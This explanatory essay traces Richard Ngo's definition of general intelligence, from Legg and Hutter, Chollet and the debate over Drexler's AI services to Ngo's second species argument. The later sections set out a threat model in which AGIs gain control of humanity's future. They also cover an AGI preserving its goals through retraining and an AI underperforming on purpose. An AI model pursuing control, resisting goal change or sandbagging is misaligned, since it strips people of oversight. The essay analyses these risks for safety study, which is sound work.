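# Richard Ngo's definition of general intelligence in "AGI Safety from First Principles"

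## Definitions and disputes that Ngo's report drew on, 2007 to 2019

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who was working on OpenAI's governance team by April 2023, according to Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a six-part report on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend), argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could threaten humanity's existence. Its definition of intelligence matters because the argument is about machines more intelligent than people, and nobody can judge whether they are possible or dangerous without knowing what they would be better at.

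Ngo wrote the report because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. The early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly, and the recent ones were brief and scattered. His definition of general intelligence, though, goes back to work that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. By early 2019, Ngo was already arguing with other researchers about what general intelligence in a machine would look like.

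### Training and generalisation

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, an engineer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and uses an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network does well on the examples. In fine-tuning, the engineer trains an already trained network further for a particular job, usually on a much smaller set of data.

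Reinforcement learning replaces the desired output with a score. The program (the "agent") takes an action, its surroundings (the "environment") return an observation and a number (the "reward"), and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a coin game as an example. Each round, the agent guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

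*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. Generalisation comes in degrees. An image classifier that correctly labels new photographs generalises a little, and a chess player who copes when someone changes the rules generalises more. Legg and Hutter write that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable after such a change, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

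### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs and software alike. They collected ten definitions by psychologists and picked out what these had in common: an individual interacting with its surroundings, some notion of success, and incomplete advance knowledge of those surroundings. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (A nearly identical sentence appears in their short earlier paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*.) The definition lists no faculties, so planning, memory and abstract reasoning count only insofar as they help the agent achieve its goals.

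Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. The goal sits inside $\mu$, because $\mu$ determines what earns reward.
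- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this number lies between 0 and 1.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments that meet this limit. "Computable" means that a program can work out the probabilities. A coin toss qualifies, since the odds are computable even though the outcome is random.
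- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has no such shortcut.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

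Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because there are infinitely many of them, so equal weights won't work, and because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers exactly and gives 58 as the next one, so 10 is the intelligent answer only because its rule is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the verbal definition as a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the mathematics. Legg and Hutter themselves point out a practical drawback, which is that no program can compute $K$ in general, so anyone who wants a score has to approximate it.

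The formula gives sensible rankings in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because many environments have some regularity it can exploit.

What the score leaves out is how an agent came by its ability. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and hence weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Developers trained one agent, call it the drilled agent, at length on each of the three. Another agent, the generalising agent, has never met any of them and manages by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Each earns 0.8 in all three environments, so each gets

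$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.8) = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.$$

Nobody could tell from the two scores which agent is which. We can add a fourth environment, of weight 1/16, that is new to both agents. If the drilled agent earns nothing there and the generalising agent earns 0.8 again, the scores become 0.70 and 0.75. The difference shows up only in environments that the developers left out of training, and here it's small.

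Legg and Hutter's sum runs over infinitely many environments, so nobody can train an agent on all of them. They also say that coping with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence lies in learning and adapting quickly. But any test that people can run will contain a finite number of tasks, and developers can train for them.

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this the centre of a critique of the whole field in November 2019. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a given task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalises. People were misled by chess because a human can only get good at it by learning, so a human's skill at chess is decent evidence of a general ability to learn. That inference fails for a machine built to play chess. Chollet identified two ideas in Legg and Hutter's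 sentence, skill at tasks ("achieve goals") and adaptability ("a wide range of environments"). He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and its experience.

### General ability without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had separated learning from skill earlier the same year, for a different purpose. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. An expert who could no longer form new memories after an injury would still solve hard problems brilliantly. The two abilities nearly always occur together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it, and releasing a version that performs without learning further.

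Drexler used this to build a picture of advanced AI that he called comprehensive AI services. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a service as a system that does one kind of task, with limits on its output, resources and time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate text and would have no use for long-term plans about the world.

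For Drexler, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a collection of specialised services can have it without any single system possessing it. There will always be some task that none of the existing services covers, but he argues that building a new service is also a task that services can perform. When a client wants something new, some services interpret the request and suggest designs, others build and test a system (perhaps by training a network or combining existing services), and others monitor and upgrade the product.

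Drexler expected progress in AI services to be self-reinforcing. He argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and that better research services will then produce better services of every kind. The argument doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself or pursues its own goals, and Drexler thought such an agent would add little value.

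Shah agreed that services would probably come first but doubted the rest. Shah thought deep learning had shown that training one network end to end, from raw input to final output, works better than a structure that engineers have divided into parts. This had happened in computer vision and language processing. Shah therefore expected a single AGI to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

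Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing a reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019), on 12 January 2019. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Three of his supporting arguments concern generality.

Ngo first argued that many complex tasks don't split cleanly, and used writing the reply itself as an example. It required keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and a lot of background knowledge, and which kept changing during the writing. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing, or what would pass between them. One essay is thin evidence, but Ngo also cited the same record of end-to-end training that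 Shah did. Ngo objected to the requirement that humans specify the modules and their connections, or at least understand them, but not to modular systems in general. Without some such requirement, the word "service" loses its meaning, because each lobe of the human brain would count as one.

Even where tasks can be separated, people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a planning service need largely the same abilities, it's probably cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system. A system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do also saves its owners the cost of retraining. Ngo argued that such a system is no longer a service in Drexler's sense and is instead the sort of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about.

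Shah was only partly persuaded. In the discussion that followed, Shah pointed out that a service can have broad understanding, as Drexler's translation example was meant to show. Ngo had used human evolution as a reason to expect unified agents, but Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide. They agreed on the crux of their disagreement, which Shah identified as the question of how far tasks decompose.

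Ngo was also "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before the first superhuman AGI is built. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without producing general reasoning. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, and still not understand law as a lawyer does. Society might then change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way Ngo had in mind. An earlier wording of this concession mentioned only services that were limited but superhuman in many ways. Ngo made it more specific after a commenter asked whether computers had already met that standard when they beat people at arithmetic. Ngo added that the new version would be false if doing human jobs well turned out to require capabilities close to AGI.

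### What should count as AGI

This dispute was partly about how to define "AGI". Ngo had complained that "service" was fuzzy. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that "AGI" was crisp by comparison, because it meant something that approximates an expected utility maximiser, which is a system that ranks all outcomes on one consistent scale and picks the action with the best average result. Ngo disagreed, arguing that AGIs might turn out to be maximisers of this kind but that this should not be part of the definition. He considered it an open empirical question whether the first system able to do everything we expect of an AGI would be such a maximiser.

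Shah took a position between them. He thought it reasonable to describe the "AGI agent" that Drexler was arguing against, loosely, as an approximate utility maximiser. But taken literally the description excludes nothing, because for any behaviour someone can write down a utility function that gives it the top score and every alternative zero. Dai then proposed that the system's internal workings should resemble a maximiser's, but almost at once found this too broad as well, since it would include systems that care only about abstract worlds or about the next few moments. Dai next suggested a system that tries to steer the future according to some ordering of preferences and has a wide range of competences for doing so. Shah answered that one *could* say a calculator has preferences, but that this tells you very little about calculators. Nor would it tell you much about the reinforcement-learning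 systems of the day, which looked more like learned routines than pursuers of long-term aims.

The definition of AGI changes what the argument with Drexler is about. If AGI means breadth, then Drexler's services, taken together, are an AGI, as Shah noticed, and the open question is whether AGI will arrive as one agent or as many bounded parts. The services are an alternative to AGI only if AGI has to pursue goals, in which case the question is whether anyone will build it at all. Ngo chose breadth, and in the same discussion used "AGI" as an umbrella term for any technology able to do basically all human cognitive tasks. A forecast of AGI in this sense implies nothing about what the system will pursue, so anyone who wants to argue that AGI is dangerous has to make that case separately.

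## How the 2020 report defines general intelligence

Ngo defines intelligence as "the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks", a wording he attributes to Legg. The definition appears in the report's first chapter, "Superintelligence", which is about what AIs might be able to do. A later chapter deals with goals.

Under this definition alone, an agent trained specifically for each task counts as just as intelligent as one that generalises. Legg and Hutter's score has the same problem. Ngo therefore distinguishes two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it has to do. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Most of the chapter depends more on this distinction than on the definition.

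### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still have to design a separate way of applying to each task. Computers are similar, because one machine can run any program but somebody has to write each program in detail. Ngo put the reinforcement-learning systems of 2020 in the same group. They played Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota very well, but each system did well only at the task it had a lot of experience with. Ngo was sceptical of Drexler's expectation that this way of building AI would reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks.

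Ngo's example of generalisation is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It then got the best results to date on many other language tasks without any fine-tuning for them, whereas earlier systems had scored well only after training on the particular task and dataset. Its successor, GPT-3, did more. Ngo attributes this to a cognitive skill that such models acquire, an understanding of the syntax and meaning of language, which is useful well beyond word prediction. Prediction could teach this skill because guessing the next word of "The keys to the cabinet..." takes enough grammar to prefer "are" to "is", and "She put on a coat because it was..." calls for some knowledge of coats. Still, the new tasks were fairly similar to GPT-2's training. They all consisted of text, and a large collection of web pages contains plenty of summaries,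 translations and answered questions to learn from.

Humans generalise much further. Ngo describes evolution as training that gave our species rapid learning, sensory and motor processing, and social skills. Childhood is further training that refines these and adds language and a detailed knowledge of modern society. Almost none of this training involves the work that adults do for a living, yet people can learn a job such as auditing accounts in a few years. Ngo singles out abstraction, the skill of extracting the structure that different situations share, which saves people from learning about each situation separately. Communication and an understanding of other minds let people share ideas, so humanity can make great progress within years or decades instead of waiting for evolution.

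Ngo treats the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks more or less as they like. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced humans, who have different strategies and styles. This could count as one task, or as two tasks with AlphaZero generalising from the first to the second. Either way, Ngo notes, the two kinds of play are very similar. He expected AIs to do many economically important tasks by generalising from experience with very different ones, which would require far better generalisation than the reinforcement-learning systems of the time had. But he gives no way to measure how different two tasks are, so people can still disagree about how much a system has generalised.

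### Why an AI chief executive would have to generalise

Ngo expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Other jobs would resist it for much longer. His example is the chief executive of a company, and the argument runs like this:

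1. A CEO sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its competitors and on governments, and on how all of this will change over the next few decades.
2. To train a system directly for the job, developers would need a huge amount of experience of the job for it to learn from. Reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks.
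3. Developers can't generate that experience in a simulation, as they do for games, because the simulation would have to include too much of the world.
4. They can't collect it from real companies either, because there are too few CEOs.
5. A system that learned general skills elsewhere doesn't need so much of it. Developers could, for instance, train an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world. Even if that world is very different from ours, the agent may learn to plan and to learn quickly, and could then adapt to a real company with little further training, as human CEOs do.
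6. So developers will probably have generalisation-based AIs that can run a company well before they can train an AI directly for the job.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little data step 4 leaves. If 10,000 large companies each had a CEO who made 100 major decisions a year, and somebody had kept good records for 50 years, there would be data on 50 million decisions, a twentieth of a billion. The data would be less useful than that total suggests, because the results of a merger take years to appear, nobody can rerun it with a different choice, and the records leave out most of what the CEO knew at the time.

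Ngo says that roughly the same argument applies to other influential jobs, such as those of entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who establish new paradigms. He allows that a "herculean" effort at direct training, with help from task-based AIs, might produce a superhuman CEO. His conclusion is only about which approach will succeed first. It requires both that direct training is hard and that generalising from a simulated world to a real company is easier. His evidence for the second claim is the human example and, more weakly, the language models.

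Somebody who shares Drexler's view would object to step 1 that, although there are few CEOs, there are many speeches and hiring decisions, so developers could train one service on speeches and another on hiring. Ngo would have to answer, as he did to Drexler in 2019, that such tasks can't be neatly separated, because a good speech for one company may be a disaster for another. The CEO example makes this answer more vivid but doesn't settle the dispute.

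Another worry is that general intelligence may have required something peculiar to human evolution or human brains. Some people have suggested that a social "arms race" among our ancestors produced the social intelligence needed for large-scale cultural transmission. Ngo replies that developers could recreate this and most other such features in artificial training environments and neural networks. Quantum properties of neurons would be very hard to simulate precisely, but he thinks conditions in the brain are too messy for intelligence to depend on effects at that scale. This is a decent argument that AGI is possible, but a weaker one about how hard it would be to build, because developers who can recreate any given feature may still not know which one they need.

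Ngo concludes that people will very likely be able to eventually build AIs that generalise well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract tasks with little data, like running a company. He calls these systems AGIs. He says many researchers expect them within this century, but he doesn't discuss timing further because the rest of the report doesn't depend on it.

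The 2020 definition is narrower than Ngo's 2019 usage, in which "AGI" covered any technology able to do basically all human cognitive tasks. The definition now also depends on how a system achieves its performance. If developers somehow trained a system separately on every human job, it would be highly intelligent by the chapter's first sentence but not an AGI.

### Changes of wording

An early commenter quoted a previous version of the chapter's opening, in which Ngo gave Legg's definition and then objected that it combines understanding how to perform a task with being motivated to use that understanding. He restricted "intelligence" to the understanding, which he thought closer to common usage, and left motivation for the next chapter. Shah used the same restriction in his summary of the report for the Alignment Newsletter, describing intelligence as whether a system "could" do a wide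 range of tasks. The commenter liked the split but added that a system probably needs some minimum competence before anyone judging by behaviour alone can detect its goals.

That passage is not on the current page, where Ngo defines intelligence simply as the ability to do well. The next sentence still partly reflects it, because he writes of agents that "understand" how to do well at many tasks.

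On 23 June 2021, a reader called Linch objected that Ngo had changed Legg's meaning. Legg and Hutter wrote about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, while Ngo wrote about doing well on cognitive tasks. Linch gave the example of a child taking Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual pattern puzzles, without any particular interest in it. Linch thought Ngo's wording was closer to what people usually mean by human intelligence, while Legg and Hutter's was closer to what people usually mean by machine intelligence.

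Ngo replied two days later that he had intended only a slight rephrasing, for readers who don't know reinforcement learning. Since Legg and Hutter's environments include the goal, "task" is an accurate name for them. They also include the agent's body, and the agent itself only sends instructions. A reader who doesn't know this might think a physically stronger agent counts as more intelligent, so Ngo added "cognitive".

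The reply addresses "tasks" and "environments" but not really the bored child, an example Ngo said he didn't see the point of. A child who could solve the puzzles but doesn't bother gets a low score, and so does badly if judged by results. Under the version the early commenter quoted, the child is still just as intelligent, because the child has the understanding and lacks only the motivation. The difference matters for an AI that performs below its ability.

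After learning that the reward was part of the environment, Linch became less sure of the objection and raised another. If intelligence means success across environments, then greater intelligence can never be a disadvantage overall. Suppose three strategies have expected payoffs of 10, −10 and 20. The one with −10 is the least intelligent by definition, even if it comes from running the first one's learning algorithm with more computing power. Linch wanted it to be an empirical question whether smarter agents do better. The problem is more pressing when there are several agents. An agent that can prove it is dim may win the trust of others and so do better than a clever one, and it seems odd to call the dim agent more intelligent.

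Ngo was willing to accept, in most cases, the odd conclusion that extra memory or computing power makes an agent less intelligent if it makes the agent do worse across a sensibly chosen set of environments. But he liked the example with several agents, and he agreed that it would be better to define intelligence by cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, than by results. He thought the behavioural definition had been a good start when people were much more averse to talk of AGI. He would now prefer a cognitive definition even if both ranked every possible agent in the same order, because it would be more helpful for thinking about AGI.

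Ngo still didn't have a precise definition of AGI in March 2022, when Daniel Filan asked him for one in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He answered that AGI is AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence that humans have. He admitted that this isn't precise, saying that memory and planning are obviously components but that nobody could yet say which combinations of them amount to general intelligence. His answer is close to circular, but it shows that he thought of good performance as the result of something inside the system.

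### How little training is "little"?

Shlegeris, Gleave and Graves, who commented on a draft of the report, asked what counts as "little" training. Gleave described a set of narrow AIs that quickly train other narrow AIs. Someone who gives the set a new task soon gets a system that can do it, much as a client of Drexler's services would. From the outside, this looks like generalisation.

Ngo replied that the important factor is how much learning the agent itself has to do. An AGI would need weeks or months to learn a new task, whereas an AI needed centuries of subjective time to learn StarCraft. Subjective time is the time that passes for the agent in the game, regardless of how fast the computers run.

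The StarCraft figure comes from systems like the one in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the first AI to defeat a top professional player. Its developers first trained a network to imitate recorded human games, then had many versions of it play one another. Each agent went through up to 200 years, or 2,400 months, of play. In an online question session, Vinyals, one of the developers, put this at about 10 million games of ten minutes each. An agent that could learn the game in one month of experience would need 1/2,400 as much as AlphaStar did, and one that took six months would need 1/400. AlphaStar had also learned only part of the game, since its developers trained it to play one of the three races against that same race, on one map.

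DeepMind ran this training in 14 calendar days, so the agent with the most practice played at roughly 5,200 times normal speed. AlphaStar would pass Ngo's test if he were counting calendar time, because two weeks falls within his "weeks or months".

Counting experience also deals with Gleave's case. If the narrow AIs produce a StarCraft player in a fortnight by training it on 200 years of games, the learning still took 200 years of experience, whether we call the new player or the whole set the agent. If the set could produce a good player from a month's worth of games, Ngo would have little reason to deny that it generalises. His measure can therefore include systems made of many parts, but only if they don't need enormous experience of each new task.

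The measure is harder to apply outside games. Experience in StarCraft can be measured in game time, but it's unclear how many subjective years a language model spends reading. Ngo also counts only the learning that a new task requires, not the enormous amount of earlier training that made quick learning possible. This excludes both GPT-3's earlier training and the millions of years of evolution behind a person.

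In the interview with Filan, Ngo connected quick learning with two other things people mean by generality: coping with a wide range of environments, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. Memorised rules of thumb can be enough for a system in a narrow domain, but a system with little data, varied surroundings or a long task has to "get more out of less". This view is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, although Ngo's 2020 definition is still about how well the system performs in the end.

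### "Human-level" and the question of a single scale

Garfinkel, another commenter on the draft, objected that the phrase "human-level" assumes a single scale of intelligence. For decades, for example, computers were far better than people at arithmetic but could barely hold a conversation. If an AI's abilities are this uneven, it may never be level with humans, but instead be ahead at some things and behind at others for a long period.

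Filan asked Ngo a similar question in 2022, whether intelligence is something that one can have more or less of. Ngo called this a good first approximation and cited a parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The joke is that size has several dimensions, such as height, weight and width, with no single criterion for when one thing is bigger than another, but it obviously makes sense to talk about machines that are bigger than humans. He also hoped for a better theory of intelligence. The industrial revolution greatly increased people's ability to harness energy before anyone had a precise concept of it, and the concept of intelligence might become precise in the same way. The intuition he trusted most was that faster or larger brains get better at a lot of things at once.

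The parody works well for extreme cases. A cargo ship is taller, wider and heavier than a person, so we can call it bigger without deciding how much height matters relative to weight. Similarly, an AI that outdoes people at practically every cognitive task is more intelligent than people under any reasonable way of combining the tasks. But Garfinkel's objection was about "human-level", and the analogy supports that objection. A five-metre aluminium ladder is much taller than a person but much lighter, so there is no good way to say whether it is human-sized.

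Ngo's definition of AGI doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it requires human-level performance on each of many tasks, and an AI can be compared with people one task at a time. But it doesn't specify which tasks make up "a wide range". An AI that is far better than people at nine tasks in ten and hopeless at the tenth may or may not qualify, depending on which tasks the range includes. Ngo says only that it must include some tasks with little data, such as running a company, so a system that excels only where data is plentiful isn't an AGI, however many tasks it can do.

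## From general intelligence to the "second species" argument

Ngo defines AGI in order to argue that building it could make people lose control of their future. Humans control the world more than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo expects AIs eventually to outdo people at the kinds of tasks that keep people in control. If those AIs don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He calls this the second species argument. He notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*, because the fate of gorillas now depends almost entirely on what people do.

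The report, which Ngo published on 28 September 2020, divides the argument into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. Building such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a reader's summary, compares the premises to pillars holding up the conclusion, so the conclusion falls if any premise fails.

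Ngo's definition of intelligence bears directly on the premise that superhuman AI is coming, and much less on the other three premises. Suppose a reader gives that premise a 90% probability and, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true, gives 70% to large-scale goals, 50% to conflict and 60% to control. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 19%. If Ngo convinced this reader completely that superhuman AI is coming, the figure would rise only to 21%.

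### From AGI to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Ngo interprets "greatly" as doing better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. To be superintelligent at chemistry, for example, an AI would have to outperform all the world's chemists working together, not just each one individually. This demanding standard suits the argument because an AI that tried to take control would have to contend with more than one person at a time.

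Garfinkel's objection to "human-level" also applies to "much more intelligent than humans", and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise holds that any single-number measure of general intelligence would be arbitrary. The second species argument doesn't need such a measure, because it depends on how AIs compare with people at the tasks that confer control, such as inventing technology and running institutions. An AI that excelled at these tasks would be just as worrying even if it were bad at reading clocks.

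Ngo thinks it is hard to deny that superintelligence is possible in principle, because human brains have limits, such as speed, that AIs could escape. Transistors pass signals about four million times as quickly as neurons, and Ngo says that a speedup this large would let an AGI do as much thinking in minutes or hours as a person does in years or decades. His wording understates the speedup, since an AGI running four million times as fast as a person would do about 7.6 years of human thinking in a minute and about 456 years in an hour. A speedup of about 88,000 times would be enough to fit 30 years of thinking into three hours.

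The four million figure is a ratio of signal speeds, but the ratio of thinking speeds could be very different. If the machine needs 1,000 signals one after another where a brain needs one, its advantage drops to 4,000, and it does about five and a half months of human thinking in an hour. That would still be a huge advantage for purely mental work, but it would help much less with work that involves waiting for a crop to grow or a customer to reply.

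Ngo adds that a neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a human brain, and that brain size is part of why people are more capable than most animals. Evolution has also had little time to select for language and mathematics, so there should be easy improvements on human performance in both. All of these count as gains in intelligence under Legg's definition. A very fast AGI with ordinary human insight would have the same effect on the world even if someone who reserved the word "intelligence" for depth of insight called it no more intelligent than a person.

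### Copies, culture and better successors

Ngo expects AI to pass the human level through more computing power, better algorithms and better data, which have driven progress so far. He also says replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement will contribute more as AIs become more intelligent.

An AI is easy to replicate because a copy has all the skills and knowledge of the original. Running a copy also takes little compute compared with training, which usually involves running many copies much faster than any real job requires. As a rough illustration, a company with enough computers to run 100,000 copies at once during training can put about that many to work when training ends. Copying an AI of 2020 let people use it in more places but didn't enable it to do new tasks. AGIs should be able to split a hard problem into parts, as people do, so a large group of them could solve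 problems that one could not. Ngo, following Bostrom, calls such a group a collective AGI, and thinks we should expect superintelligence to take this form by default.

This is why "species" is a better word here than "system". It compares AIs to a population whose members share abilities, can multiply and divide up labour, and don't all depend on any single member. AIs would multiply far faster than animals because a new copy doesn't have to grow up. But the word also suggests that the members have interests of their own, and being easy to copy isn't evidence of that. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* objects, in the spirit of Drexler's work on AI services, that intelligence is a capacity and a resource for solving problems, not an entity like a person. On that view, a hundred thousand copies might just be more capacity for solving problems, rather than a group with shared interests. Ngo leaves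 this open in his discussion of superintelligence, where he asks whether the members of a collective AGI would want to cooperate.

If AGIs did cooperate, they could learn from one another, as people do. Ngo credits this ability with the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years. He sees little reason to think that humans are as good at it as possible, and says AGIs could surpass us at it by more than we surpass chimpanzees. When Shah said he had trouble seeing the point of this part of the report, Ngo replied that humans became smart through cultural evolution and that the standard arguments about AI safety leave this out.

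Ngo uses "recursive improvement" to mean that AGIs improve the training of their successors, which then do the same for theirs. He thinks nearly all of a neural network's intelligence comes from training, so earlier writers' usual picture of a single AI rewriting its own source code is wrong for these systems. An AGI that edited its own weights would be like a person trying to become smarter through brain surgery, though with much more precise tools. It would more probably change its design or training method and then train much more. People already make new AIs this way, so improvement can become recursive gradually, as Drexler also expected.

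How fast this would go depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, raised the problem that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Suppose each generation of AIs does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first improvement takes a year. If every improvement requires the same amount of research, the next ones take six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years. If each requires three times as much research as the last, the next ones take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Ngo also points out that retraining may have to wait for computing power, however quickly an AGI thinks of better algorithms. If retraining always takes four months, generations must be at least four months apart. These limits affect how long people would have to react, but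 they don't prevent AIs from eventually becoming superintelligent.

Ngo argues that an AGI that wants to keep its goals must make sure that retraining won't change them, which is much like the problem that safety researchers are working on. He thinks this should make us more optimistic that people will solve it before a misaligned AGI improves itself. Several readers objected that wanting to solve a problem doesn't make it easier, and that if it is hard for people but easy for the AGI, the AGI will solve it first. An AGI might also not care whether its goals survive. Ngo's argument supports only the weaker claim that a cautious AGI might delay improving itself.

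### Intelligence without large-scale goals

The alignment researcher Joe Carlsmith gives an even shorter version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith says this is "very far from airtight logic", but likes it as a way to prompt the right intuition. He compares it to meeting aliens, but notes that we get to build these ones. In a footnote, he adds what he says when there is more time: if superintelligent AIs end up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, we won't be able to stop them. The short version omits this condition, which Ngo tries to support with his premises about goals.

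Ngo starts from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win a war will both benefit from surviving, acquiring resources and developing technology. But the thesis predicts dangerous behaviour only from agents whose goals are large enough for such things to be useful, and which pursue them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo breaks this kind of agency down into six traits:

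- Self-awareness: the AI understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained on abstract third-person data might understand physics superbly and have no picture of itself.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. Developers might train an AI to consider only certain kinds of plan.
- Consequentialism: it chooses plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also follow rules about which actions are acceptable.
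- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or in the distant future.
- Coherence: all of it works towards the plan it judges best. People lack this when they are in two minds.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change instead of repeating the same routine.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around congestion.

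None of the six traits follows from doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo thinks that intelligence makes them easier to acquire, but that they won't appear unless training selects for them. He can imagine language models that answer questions no person can answer but have none of the six traits, much as the human visual system does very useful cognition without having goals of its own. He also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills which seem hard to people are often easy for AIs and vice versa. An AI that does scientific research may be easier to build than one that wants things, even though research feels harder to us than wanting does.

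Ngo also gives reasons to expect AIs to be agents. An AI that learns in a complex simulated world will usually do better if it considers the long-term effects of its actions, so training there would select for agency. Companies will also prefer agents because they are more useful. One reader added that somebody could easily make a system without goals part of one that has them, for instance by having a mediocre stock-trading program ask a brilliant question-answering system what to do next. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stay safe by building only tools, and it can arise even if the tool itself develops none of the traits of agency.

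Generalisation lets AIs do jobs they never trained for, such as running a company, and it may also extend their goals beyond anything in their training. Developers can't train an AI on tasks that last for decades and span the world, so training won't directly select for goals of that size. But evolution didn't select for them in humans either, and some people now hope to influence events centuries away. Ngo suggests that an agent's goals are made of its concepts, and that they extend to new situations when the concepts do. An AI that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere.

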